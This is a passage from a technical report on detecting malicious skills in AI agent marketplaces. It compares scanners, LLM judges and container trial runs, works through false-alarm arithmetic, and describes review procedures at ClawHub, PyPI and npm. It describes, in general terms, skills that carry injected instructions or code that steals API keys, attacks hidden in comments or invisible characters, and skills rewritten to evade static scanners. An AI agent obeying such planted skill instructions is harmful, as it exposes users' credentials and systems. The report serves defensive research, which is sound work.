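| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 0.33 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| YARA | 73 | 0.91 | 49 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Cisco, default | 73 | 0.91 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 | 0.85 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number between 0 and 1:

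F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A check with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

More than half of the 140 skills in the sample are malicious, so a program that flagged every skill without examining it would score an F1 of 0.73, slightly above 0.72. Only Cisco's default configuration scored higher than this program would. Part of the failure is that OSS-Detect-Backdoor and YARA, neither of which was designed for skills, raised more alerts on benign skills than on malicious ones. OSS-Detect-Backdoor averaged 11.7 alerts on a benign skill and 6.3 on a malicious one, and YARA averaged 106 and 60.

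The language model made Cisco's scanner worse in this test, but the model was Qwen3 8B, a small one that the researchers ran themselves. In *MalSkillBench*, the same scanner with the larger GPT-5.4 mini caught 92.7% of malicious skills and flagged 37% of benign ones (1,465 of 4,000). The two tests used different samples, so the model may not account for the whole improvement, but the result with Qwen3 8B is poor evidence against language models in general.

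### What the trial run added

Truong-Le and colleagues then tested their system with different kinds of evidence. The same group of language models reached the verdict each time, with Qwen3.5 122B planning the investigation and making the final decision.

| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
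| Content and static alerts | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and trial run | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content, static alerts and trial run | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The trial run produced the largest gain, catching nine more malicious skills and raising 16 fewer false alarms than content alone. With static alerts but no trial run, the system flagged so few skills that it missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. Adding static alerts to the trial run gained five detections and lost none. That difference is small, and if static alerts were as likely to lose a detection as to gain one, all five changes would be gains about one time in 32.

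The larger gain may not have come from running the skills. The agent in the container was Claude Opus 4.8, which read each skill and reported the instructions it refused to follow. The configurations without a trial run lacked this second review by what is probably a more capable model. Separating the two effects would have required a test in which Opus read the skills without running anything.

The sample may also make trial runs look more effective than they are. Most malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* were included because their attack showed up in a container, so the skills drawn from it probably under-represent attacks that stay hidden in a trial.

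Each skill had only one trial run, and both configurations with trial evidence used the records saved from that run. A second run might include different actions and change some verdicts. The researchers also timed only the final reasoning stage, so the study doesn't show how long a complete check takes.

They did not test attackers who adapt to the system either. Lan and Xiao ran a similar test with their own detector, which had caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and flagged 4 of 50 benign ones. They repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to look less suspicious. Two static scanners caught all 20 at first and none after one or two rounds, while trial runs still caught 19 or 20. But the rewriting process kept the versions that best evaded the static scanners, so the result doesn't show how trial runs would fare against an attacker who targets them.

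### The false alarm on research-lookup

The complete system raised five false alarms, on the same five benign skills as the version without static alerts. One of these skills was research-lookup, which helps an agent find scientific literature. Its documentation includes instructions for the user to install a vendor's program by downloading a script and running it immediately. The skill's own code reads an API key from an environment variable and sends it to OpenRouter, the service the key is for.

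The trial run found nothing seriously wrong and scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35, but the final verdict was malware, with a score of 92. One finding in the final report describes the installation command as a benign setup instruction, with a stated confidence of 100%. Another describes the same command as remote code execution, with 92% confidence. The report also lists the use of the API key as data theft, with 90% confidence, but a further finding describes the theft as unconfirmed.

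The reasoning stage had contradictory findings about the same lines and accepted the more alarming ones. The final score equals the confidence of the remote-execution finding, which suggests but doesn't prove that this finding decided the verdict. The installation command carries the usual risk of an outside installer, but the alarm about the key is wrong. Truong-Le and colleagues present the case as one way a false alarm can arise and do not claim that it explains the other four.

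### How *MalSkillBench* verified its samples

The benchmark contains 3,944 malicious skills, but only 3,214 of them passed a trial run. A language model wrote those 3,214 by inserting known attacks into descriptions of ordinary skills. Two researchers reviewed another 703 from public sources by hand, and the remaining 27 came from the test files of existing scanners.

Each generated skill came with a list of expected signs, such as a server it should contact or a file it should open. An agent used the skill in a Docker container for up to six minutes while monitoring tools recorded what the agent and every program it started did. The records were checked for the expected signs with a fixed rule, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred. The skill passed if the rule matched or the model gave at least 70% confidence that the behaviour had occurred. If the skill failed,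 the generator received an explanation and tried again, up to a limit.

For attacks consisting only of instructions, the model judged the agent's written answer, and a refusal counted as success. "Verified" therefore means different things for different skills in this benchmark. A skill with harmful code usually left traces in the system records, but any of the 1,300 skills with harmful instructions may have passed because the agent recognised the attack and refused.

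Two reviewers examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label. The reviewers in the marketplace study by Etteib and colleagues disagreed on a third of flagged skills, so the generated attacks are probably more clear-cut than suspicious skills in a real marketplace.

The public malicious skills are real but very similar to one another. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake required program. Scanner rankings therefore vary greatly depending on the test skills.

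| Scanner | Recall on all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall on the 703 public ones | False alarms on 4,000 benign skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal recognises the malware that most of the public skills deliver, but detects few of the skills whose harm lies in their instructions. Its four false alarms also understate how often it flags benign skills, because the benign skills in the test are popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, so the test is unlikely to include benign skills that VirusTotal had already blocked. Snyk's result on the full collection is far below the 90% to 100% that the company claims for its critical-level detectors.

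### Why a quiet run does not prove a skill safe

A trial shows only what happened with one task, in one environment, over a few minutes. A malicious skill may do nothing harmful during a trial because the task didn't call for the harmful step, the container lacked the file it targets, or the agent completed the task another way.

A trial run can fail to reveal a malicious skill even when the testers know what to look for. *MalSkillBench*'s generator produced 3,757 candidates, all written to be malicious, and 543 of them (14%) never showed their intended behaviour convincingly enough to pass. The failure rate was 37.5% for attacks hidden in comments or invisible characters. Some of the failed candidates were probably broken attacks that would never work, but others might have worked with a different task or agent.

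Without guidance, trial runs can miss almost all malicious skills. When Li and colleagues ran ordinary tasks without first studying the skill's files, their system caught 8% of malicious skills in one benchmark and 4% in another, with no false alarms. When they used source analysis to decide what to test, it caught about 96% and 95%. Trial runs may therefore be most useful for testing specific suspicions from static analysis. Unlike Truong-Le and colleagues, Li and colleagues require a completed harmful effect, so a refusal alone would not count.

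Repeating the run makes it easier to detect harm that appears at random. *SkillScan* offers one, three or seven runs. If one ordinary task in five triggers the harm and the tasks are independent, a single run misses it 80% of the time, three runs 51% and seven runs 21%. If the harm depends on a date next month or on a file that the container doesn't have, seven runs are no better than one. *SkillScan* can also keep the container running longer to catch delayed actions, but it will miss any that would occur after the container stops.

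A failed run can also look harmless, for example when a missing program stops the skill before it reaches the harmful step. Lan and Xiao's system tries to repair the setup and run the task again, and returns "uncertain" if the records still don't support a judgment. Li and colleagues use the verdict "unresolved" when a test never reaches the behaviour it was meant to examine. If a scanner reports failed runs as "no threats found", its users can't tell whether a skill behaved well or failed to run.

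## False alarms when malicious skills are rare

Many of the tests described so far used samples in which about half of the skills were malicious. In a marketplace, perhaps two in 1,000 are. Even if a check has the same recall and false-positive rate in both settings, its precision is lower in the marketplace, because a much larger share of the skills there are benign and could be flagged by mistake.

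### From prevalence to precision

As in the cost calculation, let q be the prevalence, r the recall and a the false-positive rate. Of all the skills examined, the check correctly flags a share q·r and wrongly flags a share (1 − q)·a, so its precision is

P = q·r / [q·r + (1 − q)·a]

Suppose a marketplace runs a check with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 22% on 10,000 skills. These are roughly the rates of the SkillScreen model at its lower threshold. If 0.2% of the skills are malicious, the check catches nearly all 20 of them. It also flags 22% of the other 9,980, producing 2,196 false alarms.

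| Prevalence | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 2,198 | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 20 of 20 | 2,196 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99 of 100 | 2,178 | 4.3% |
| 4% | 396 of 400 | 2,112 | 16% |
| 12% | 1,188 of 1,200 | 1,936 | 38% |

The bottom row uses the share that Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc. Even then, most flags would have been wrong.

Writing the formula in terms of odds shows which rate matters most:

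P / (1 − P) = [q / (1 − q)] · (r / a)

A flag multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by r/a, the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 4.5 here. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a flag raises the odds from 1:499 to about 1:111. Perfect recall would barely improve those odds. Cutting the false-positive rate to 2.2% would raise precision to 8%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for half of the flags to be right.

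In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about programs that watch computers for signs of a break-in. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the thing it detects is. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in these programs' performance. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required rate may in some cases be too low to achieve.

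### What the published shares count

The result of this calculation depends on q. Published shares of "bad" skills range from 0.1% to 46.8%, mostly because the sources counted different things.

Yi Liu led two of the largest studies, both using skills from the listing sites SkillsMP and Skills.rest. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for vulnerabilities in 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for malicious skills among 98,380 collected a month later. The share of skills reported as vulnerable in the first study was about 160 times the share reported as malicious in the second.

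| Share | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Etteib and colleagues | Skills that two reviewers classed as malicious |
| 0.16% | Liu and colleagues, malware study | Skills that behaved suspiciously in a container and that two reviewers confirmed as malicious |
| 1.9% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills confirmed as malicious by hand |
| 5.2% | Liu and colleagues, vulnerability study | Skills with a high-severity pattern |
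| 6.0% | SkillsDirectory | Skills flagged by the site's own rules |
| 13.4% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills with a critical alert |
| 23.0% | Skills.sh | Skills flagged by the site's outside scanners |
| 26.1% | Liu and colleagues, vulnerability study | Skills with any of 14 risky patterns |
| 36.8% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills with an alert of any severity |
| 46.8% | ClawHub | Skills flagged by VirusTotal or the site's language model |

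The vulnerability study uses "vulnerability" to cover malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and Liu and colleagues say that their scanner can't reliably tell these apart. One of the 14 patterns is a dependency without a fixed version. Another is collecting secrets from environment variables, which is rated as high severity. The harmless meeting-minutes skill reads its API key from an environment variable, so it would match the text pattern and become a candidate. In the study, a language model then reviewed the candidates in context and reduced their number from 12,847 to 8,126.

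Liu and colleagues write that the high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills strongly suggest malicious intent. But they set each pattern's severity in advance, and nobody judged the intent behind each skill.

Two researchers checked 200 skills by hand and found 63 vulnerable. The scanner had caught 52 of these and wrongly flagged 8 other skills, a precision of 87%. That precision was possible because the broad definition of "vulnerable" covered nearly a third of the sample. If someone used the same scanner to find malicious skills, which have a prevalence of 0.16%, at most one flag in 160 would be correct.

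The malware study found a much lower share. Liu and colleagues used text patterns and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in a container with fake credentials and a 60-second limit, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers then examined the records and the code and confirmed 157 as malicious. One publisher, who impersonated well-known brands, was responsible for 85 of these. Without that publisher, the share of malicious skills would be 0.07%.

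The 157 confirmed skills are also a minimum, though it is unclear how many more there are. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classed 93.2% as malware waiting for a trigger and another 1.9% as attacks the trial had missed. Applied to all the unconfirmed candidates, those rates would add about 3,900 malicious skills and raise the prevalence to 4.2%. However, the same paper found that most of the 605 skills that did something suspicious but that the reviewers did not confirm were benign tools. It would be odd if skills that did nothing suspicious were malicious more often. The 0.16% figure has better support because the trials recorded suspicious behaviour, whereas nobody saw the dormant code do any harm.

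The malware study also compares precision figures from two different base rates. It reports a precision of 99.6% for its method and at most 1.1% for the best static scanner, and calls this a 90-fold improvement. The first figure comes from a sample of 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The second must describe the full collection, where malicious skills are rare. The calculation assumes that the scanner caught every malicious skill, so its precision on the sample would be at least 50% even if it flagged everything. The study's method averaged 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds of testing, or about 3 in total on the 150 benign skills. With that 2% false-positive rate, its precision in the full collection would be around 7%. The manual review after the trial runs is a better reason to trust the 157 than the 99.6% precision.

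Snyk's report contains three of the shares in the table. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so the 1.9% they confirmed as malicious is also a minimum. They did this work in the first days of February 2026, in the middle of ClawHavoc. Their 36.8% includes alerts for skills that read web pages or handle money, such as one that analyses a user's recurring payments. They describe these categories as risk exposure rather than malice.

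Such distinctions are easily lost. The title of Snyk's blog post about the study, as Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, refers to prompt injection in 36% of skills and "1467 Malicious Payloads". In the report itself, the scanner found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The figure of 1,467 is the number of skills with an alert of any severity, while the number of confirmed malicious skills is 76.

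The marketplaces' own figures are counts of alerts, and nobody confirmed them by hand. They help estimate the workload that scanners create, but they are weak evidence of how many skills are malicious.

### How far scanners agree

When malicious skills are rare, the share of skills that a scanner flags is close to its false-positive rate. If the scanner flags a share f, its false-positive rate is at least

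(f − q) / (1 − q)

For a scanner that flags 41.9% of skills, this is 41.8% at a prevalence of 0.2%, and still 34% at a prevalence of 12%. (The formula counts a flag on a vulnerable or dual-use skill as a false alarm, although some users would want that warning.)

Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanners on marketplace skills from their collection of 238,180. They took the results of the scanners that the marketplaces already use and also ran Cisco's scanner and an analysis by the language model GPT-5.3.

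| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | – |
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |

A scanner's false-positive rate on a benchmark may not predict how many false alarms it will raise across a whole site. VirusTotal had a false-positive rate of 0.1% in *MalSkillBench*, whose benign skills ClawHub had already screened. At that rate, it would have raised about 12 false alarms on the 12,213 skills it scanned on ClawHub, but it flagged 4,421.

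The five scanners used on Skills.sh all examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, nearly a third. Exactly one flagged 6,032 skills, two flagged 1,629, three flagged 540 and four flagged 168. All five flagged 33 skills, or 0.12% of the total.

GPT-5.3 also flagged a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged. That is little more than chance would produce, since GPT-5.3 flagged 27% of all the skills it examined on the site. But all five scanners flagged the same 33 skills, and fewer than one would be expected if they had flagged skills independently at these rates. Something about those 33 therefore triggers scanners that use very different methods. Holzbauer and colleagues do not report how many of the 33 are malicious, and a penetration-testing tool could trigger every scanner as easily as malware could.

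Counting only unanimous flags would drastically cut false alarms, but it would also miss more malicious skills. If five scanners each caught 80% of malicious skills independently, all five would flag only 33% of them. Scanners look for different things, so a lone flag can be right, and disagreement doesn't show which scanner is wrong. But malicious skills are so rare that most lone flags must be false alarms.

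### Reading a skill with its repository

A scanner usually sees only the skill's folder. The harmless meeting-minutes skill looks less suspicious to someone who can also see the project it belongs to, which is for working with the task board and has years of history and a manual that explains the upload. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many alerts would remain after considering the surrounding project in this way.

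The researchers began with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged, counting only Cisco's high and critical alerts. They excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. They then drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could download 2,887.

A language model compared each skill with its project's manual and code and scored how well they matched. To limit the cost, it read at most 200 lines of SKILL.md and the manual, and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. This score made up 70% of a combined score, and a score for the project's age, size, activity and popularity made up the other 30%. The skill's subject fitted the project at least moderately in 72% of the skill-project pairs. Only 121 pairs (4.2%) had a combined score below 40 out of 100.

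Fifteen pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. In these, the skill matched its project but the project itself looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool.

The 0.52% figure is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, where researchers had found the largest known campaign. No one established that the 15 are malicious or that the other 2,872 are benign. Two researchers independently inspected the 18 repositories still online from a random sample of 20 and judged all of them benign. Even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain none about one time in 20.

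The method also relies on the surrounding project, which the skill's author may control. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a capable attacker could build a repository that looks respectable and hide the harm elsewhere. Someone who slips an altered skill into a genuine project would not even need to build one. The result is good evidence that most of the scanners' alerts have an innocent explanation, but weaker evidence that a program can safely dismiss them.

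### Choosing a threshold

A scanner that scores each skill lets its operator decide how suspicious a skill must be before it raises an alert. Huang and colleagues studied this choice with SkillScreen, a model of two billion parameters that reads SKILL.md followed by a fixed sentence, "This AI agent skill is malicious." The model produces three numbers, for how far the text supports the sentence (z₁), contradicts it (z₂) or does neither (z₃). The score is

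s = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Each skill's score can take almost any value between 0 and 1. The researchers scored 974 labelled skills that they had kept out of training, and chose the highest threshold that still caught 99% of the malicious ones. They then applied the same threshold to 1,947 other skills, 1,500 malicious and 447 benign. Over five training runs, recall stayed close to the 99% target, at 98.7% to 99.1%, and the false-positive rate was 20.1% to 23.9%.

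When malicious skills are rare, gaining the last few percentage points of recall adds many false alarms. On this test sample, moving from the ordinary threshold of 0.5 to one that reaches 99% recall catches 51 more malicious skills and flags 86 more benign ones. Among 10,000 marketplace skills with 20 malicious ones, the same change catches less than one more malicious skill and adds more than 1,900 false alarms.

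The false-positive rate at 99% recall is also uncertain. The 15 lowest-scoring malicious skills determine the threshold, and when Huang and colleagues resampled the test data, the rate ranged from 13.5% to 37%. Several of the malicious skills that every version of the model missed have nothing harmful in SKILL.md. Their labels probably rest on code that wasn't in the model's input, and lowering the threshold to catch them mostly adds false alarms.

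Operators can hardly make this choice with prompted LLM judges. Asked for a probability, the judges in the study gave only 13 to 60 different values across nearly 2,000 skills, and a threshold cannot separate skills that share a value. If a judge gives a probability of 2% to most harmless skills and to a few well-disguised attacks, the operator can only flag all of them or none. In the test, the first threshold at which each judge reached 99% recall flagged 87% to 100% of the benign skills. Huang and colleagues note that asking the same question repeatedly, or reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, would produce finer scores.

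The judges do much better at their ordinary threshold. The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 skills with 20 malicious ones.

| Check | Malicious skills caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen at 99% recall | 19.8 | 2,255 | 0.9% |
| SkillScreen, ordinary threshold | 19.1 | 329 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning at 99% recall | 19.8 | 8,663 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary threshold | 14.4 | 70 | 17% |

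The estimate of 70 false alarms for GPT-5.5 is based on only about 3 wrongly flagged skills out of 447 benign ones, so the true number could easily be 30 or 200. Even so, a small team might prefer its short list to SkillScreen's long one and accept that it misses more than a quarter of the attacks. Using the judge to filter SkillScreen's flags has the same trade-off, because the pair catches only the attacks that both catch. Huang and colleagues describe SkillScreen at 99% recall as a way to sort skills for further examination, and say it is not precise enough to serve as an alarm.

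A threshold chosen on one collection may also fail on another. SkillScreen's fixed thresholds flagged 56% to 64% of benign test skills from sources absent from the training data, compared with 8% to 11% of the benign skills used to set the thresholds. One of the new sources contains 90 pairs of skills built from the same template, in which the benign version displays disk usage and the malicious version deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 180 skills, while GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the benign ones. The other source of benign skills consists of descriptions of security tools, which SkillScreen also flagged far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

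Huang and colleagues recommend training on benign skills from more sources. A marketplace can also check for the problem by trying a scanner on its own catalogue before switching it on. Since nearly all of the skills there are benign, the share that the scanner flags is a good estimate of its false-positive rate. The marketplace doesn't have to label any skills to get this estimate, but it can't estimate recall this way.

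### What false alarms do to publishers and users

A false alarm puts a warning on an honest publisher's work. In their malware study, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary code set off false alarms in Cisco's scanner. It flagged as code injection a standard Python function that prepares text searches, as data theft the loading of a standard web library, and as destruction a routine command for clearing a package cache. It also treated made-up keys in test files as real leaks. A publisher could avoid such alerts only by leaving out tests and examples or by writing less conventional code, neither of which makes a skill safer.

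Publishers with many skills have more chances of a false alarm. If each skill has a 19% chance of being flagged, a repository with three skills has a 47% chance of at least one flag. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the scanners on Skills.sh had flagged 19.3% of skills but at least one skill in 45.9% of repositories. Among repositories whose skills had more than 1,000 installations, the share was 61.4%. A rule that distrusts a publisher after a single flag would exclude most of the popular publishers.

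False alarms hurt developers of security tools most. The vulnerability study flagged 67.4% of skills in its security-testing category, and Liu and colleagues advise treating the flagged skills as a list for manual review, because many of these tools are dangerous by design. In the malware study, Liu and colleagues withheld authors' names and did not publicly accuse anyone in ambiguous dual-use cases. A marketplace that shows scanner results beside the publisher's name does not protect developers in this way.

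ClawHub's warnings hardly help users tell malicious skills from safe ones. The site flagged 46.8% of its skills. By Etteib and colleagues' count, at least 0.16% are malicious. If the flags covered all of those, about one flagged skill in 290 would be malicious. The true prevalence may be several times higher, but nearly all the warnings would still be false alarms. A user who avoids every flagged skill gives up almost half of the catalogue. Choosing only popular skills doesn't help much either, since the scanners on Skills.sh flagged 122 of the 755 skills with more than 1,000 installations.

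### How much review people can bear

A marketplace can have someone review each flagged skill before it warns anyone, but this costs money and takes time that few marketplaces have. In the vulnerability study, an experienced reviewer needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill, and two reviewers initially disagreed on 17% of the skills. At that speed, one person would need 14 to 28 working weeks to review the roughly 2,200 flags in the opening example and find 20 malicious skills. Reviewing the 18,412 skills flagged by ClawHub would take one to two years. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, Cisco's scanner in its default configuration wrongly flagged 33 of 60 benign skills. At that rate, it would produce more than twice as many false alarms as in the opening example.

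The work is also discouraging. If one in every 112 flagged skills is malicious, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 64% chance of finding nothing, and might naturally read the next 50 less carefully.

Package registries faced this problem earlier. For *Bad Snakes* (2023), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed people with experience of PyPI's malware checks. An earlier version, *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), reports that fewer than ten people took part directly in scanning PyPI for malware. PyPI's administrators considered even a 0.1% false-positive rate too high.

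Scanners for package registries need a very low false-alarm rate because registries receive so many uploads. *MalGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious packages, counted 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, about 1,650 a day. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce between one and two false alarms a day, and a rate of 22% would produce more than 360, for a few people who also have to deal with real malware.

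MalGuard's own results show that a scanner can come close to what the administrators want. It flagged 144 of the packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, a precision of 78%. The confirmed packages were 0.18% of the total, so malicious uploads were about as rare as malicious skills appear to be. The difference is the false-positive rate, which was 0.05%, or less than one false alarm a day. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages uploaded as demonstrations and 6 were pranks. Nobody reviewed the 64,204 packages that MalGuard did not flag, so the number of malicious packages it missed is unknown.

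The MalGuard researchers did the reviewing, with an outside expert to check the suspicious packages, and sent PyPI only the results. Administrators had removed 109 of the 113 malicious packages by the time of the paper's count. Vu and colleagues had already stressed that several parties need to share the scanning. PyPI has since made it easier to act on outside reports. In December 2024 it announced that administrators can quarantine a reported project, which stops people from installing it during the investigation. Quarantine protects users while a slow review is under way, but it also takes an honest project offline when a report is false.

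Skill marketplaces have begun to rely on the same division of labour. The two listing sites in the malware study eventually removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. The sites could check 157 reports because the researchers had already discarded more than 4,000 other candidates. If the researchers had forwarded every candidate, one reviewer spending 15 to 30 minutes on each would have needed half a year to a year to check them all.

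## Where the check takes place and how long it takes

How long a check can reasonably take depends on who is waiting for it. A publisher who has just uploaded a skill can do something else during a ten-minute check. Someone who wants to install a skill in the middle of a task probably won't wait that long, and may skip the check.

### Four points for a check

A check can take place when an author publishes a skill, a user installs it, an agent loads it, or a new version replaces it. The tolerable delays in the table are rough judgments, not measurements.

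| Point | Who waits | Tolerable delay | Information available | Who can override the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The publisher | Minutes to hours | The files, the publisher's record and the rest of the catalogue | The marketplace's staff |
| Installation | The user | Seconds, perhaps a minute | The exact files the user will receive, and what else is on the machine | The user, or an employer that controls the machine |
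| Loading | The user, each time the agent needs the skill | About a second | The same, plus the user's task | The user, if present |
| Update | The user, who still has the old version | Days, unless the update fixes a weakness | Both versions and the earlier verdict | Whoever approved the old version |

Publication allows the most time for a first check. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the package registry npm now scans each new package before anyone can install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes and sometimes 15 or more. npm then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review, and publishers may be able to appeal a block. Publishers must declare dual-use packages and include a text file explaining their legitimate use, which gives reviewers information that the code may not contain.

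In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found no scanner on the skill marketplaces SkillsMP and Skills.rest, so people who use those sites depend on later checks.

The installer can scan a skill during installation, as Vercel's does with Snyk's scanner. A user can also have the agent run the scan. One skill on ClawHub gives the agent a standing instruction to scan every other ClawHub skill before installing it. This kind of check works only as long as the agent follows the instruction. ClawHub's audit page, *Skill Scan*, marks the scanning skill for human review, and 8 of 64 antivirus vendors flagged it as malicious, perhaps because it includes imitation malware as test files.

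A check that runs when a skill loads comes after installation, but it can still finish before the agent acts on the skill's text. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a system that examines skill files in coding agents at this point. The system made 540 calls to a language model for 1,650 test skills, so at least 1,110 skills needed no call. It caught 77% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. A low false-positive rate is especially important here because each alert interrupts someone's work. If the agent is running overnight, nobody is there to answer the alert, and the system has to either stop the task or continue despite the alert.

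When a skill is updated, the checker can compare it with the earlier version. The rule-based checks raised the same alerts for the harmless meeting-minutes skill and the thief's copy. But if the thief took over the author's account and released the copy as an update, comparing the two versions would show one changed line, which sends the API key to a new address.

### ClawHub's procedure

OpenClaw introduced automatic scanning on ClawHub in February 2026, shortly after ClawHavoc. OpenClaw described the procedure as follows:

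1. ClawHub packs the skill into a zip file with consistent compression and timestamps, and adds a file with the publisher's details and the version history.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole zip file.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal's language-model analysis, Code Insight, has already examined the same file, ClawHub receives that verdict immediately.
4. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the file. Code Insight reads SKILL.md and then the scripts and other files it refers to.
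5. ClawHub approves a skill with a benign verdict, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
6. It scans all active skills again every day.

This scan ran after publication, but by the end of May, ClawHub required skills to pass a check before entering its catalogue. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenClaw and NVIDIA, describes this check. ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan, uses a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, to reach one verdict from the publisher's record and the results from VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a set of static rules. ClawHub also produces a summary called a skill card, and the paper proposes a digital signature as a further step.

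The dataset published with the paper contains 67,453 skills. ClawScan classed 206 of them as malicious and 25,504, or 38%, as suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 and SkillSpector only 14, which suggests VirusTotal supplied most of the evidence of ordinary malware. But ClawScan received these results before classifying the skills, so part of the agreement may be due to VirusTotal's influence on its verdicts.

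VirusTotal's role then shrank. In June, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* described VirusTotal's results as telemetry that does not replace ClawHub's own analysis. Another version of the page listed VirusTotal beside SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawHub's risk analysis. By November, OpenClaw listed only the other three. Yang and colleagues don't include VirusTotal among ClawHub's scanners either. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, rather than just stopped displaying its results, it will need another way to recognise known malware.

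On ClawHub, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard cannot block a skill by themselves. If they could, the site would lose much of its catalogue, because SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues examined. In a test by the same researchers, ClawHub's static rules blocked none of 591 benign skills but caught only 7.4% of 886 malicious ones. Such rules are suitable for automatic blocking, but they leave most malicious skills for slower checks to detect.

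Users now see a result of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, or a notice that the audit is pending or has failed. Only Malicious comes with an instruction not to install the skill, and the user decides what to do about Review and Warn. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the publisher of a blocked version can download the scan results, correct the skill and upload a new version. Severe findings can also lead to a hold that keeps the publisher's future uploads hidden until someone reviews the case. ClawHub can lift the hold if it confirms a false alarm. Tessl's *clawhub moderation* lists staff commands, including ones for rescanning a skill and revoking a single version, both with a stated reason.

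An audit can take much longer than a hash lookup, even for a very short skill. OpenClaw has a diagnostic test, separate from the live system, that allows each complete ClawScan run up to 15 minutes. One test case is a single-file skill of less than 8 kilobytes whose audit had timed out on the live site.

### An organisation's catalogue of approved skills

A company can add its own check between the marketplace and its employees. For example, it can configure their agents to load skills only from an internal catalogue. When an employee requests a specific version of the meeting-minutes skill, the company copies that version into a holding area, records its source and hash, and scans it before anyone can use it.

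JFrog's software for scanning skills was still in beta when the company documented it. When someone uploads a skill to the company's repository, the software records the name, version and fingerprint and sends the files to a scanning service, which classifies the skill as safe, suspicious or malicious. An administrator can block downloads of malicious skills and have the software notify the security team about suspicious ones. The administrator can also do a dry run of a rule, which would show how many useful skills it would flag before it blocks any. JFrog offers a quick scan for large numbers of skills and a deep scan for thorough investigation.

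The company needs a named reviewer for skills the scanner can't classify as safe or malicious, and a deputy for when that person is away. An alert sent to a shared mailbox could go unread for weeks. For meeting-minutes, the reviewer would ask the team whether the address that receives the API key belongs to its task board. If it does, the reviewer approves that exact hash and records why the alert was wrong. The thief's copy would raise the same alert, but its hash would be different, so the approval would not cover it. The person who requested the skill should not approve it.

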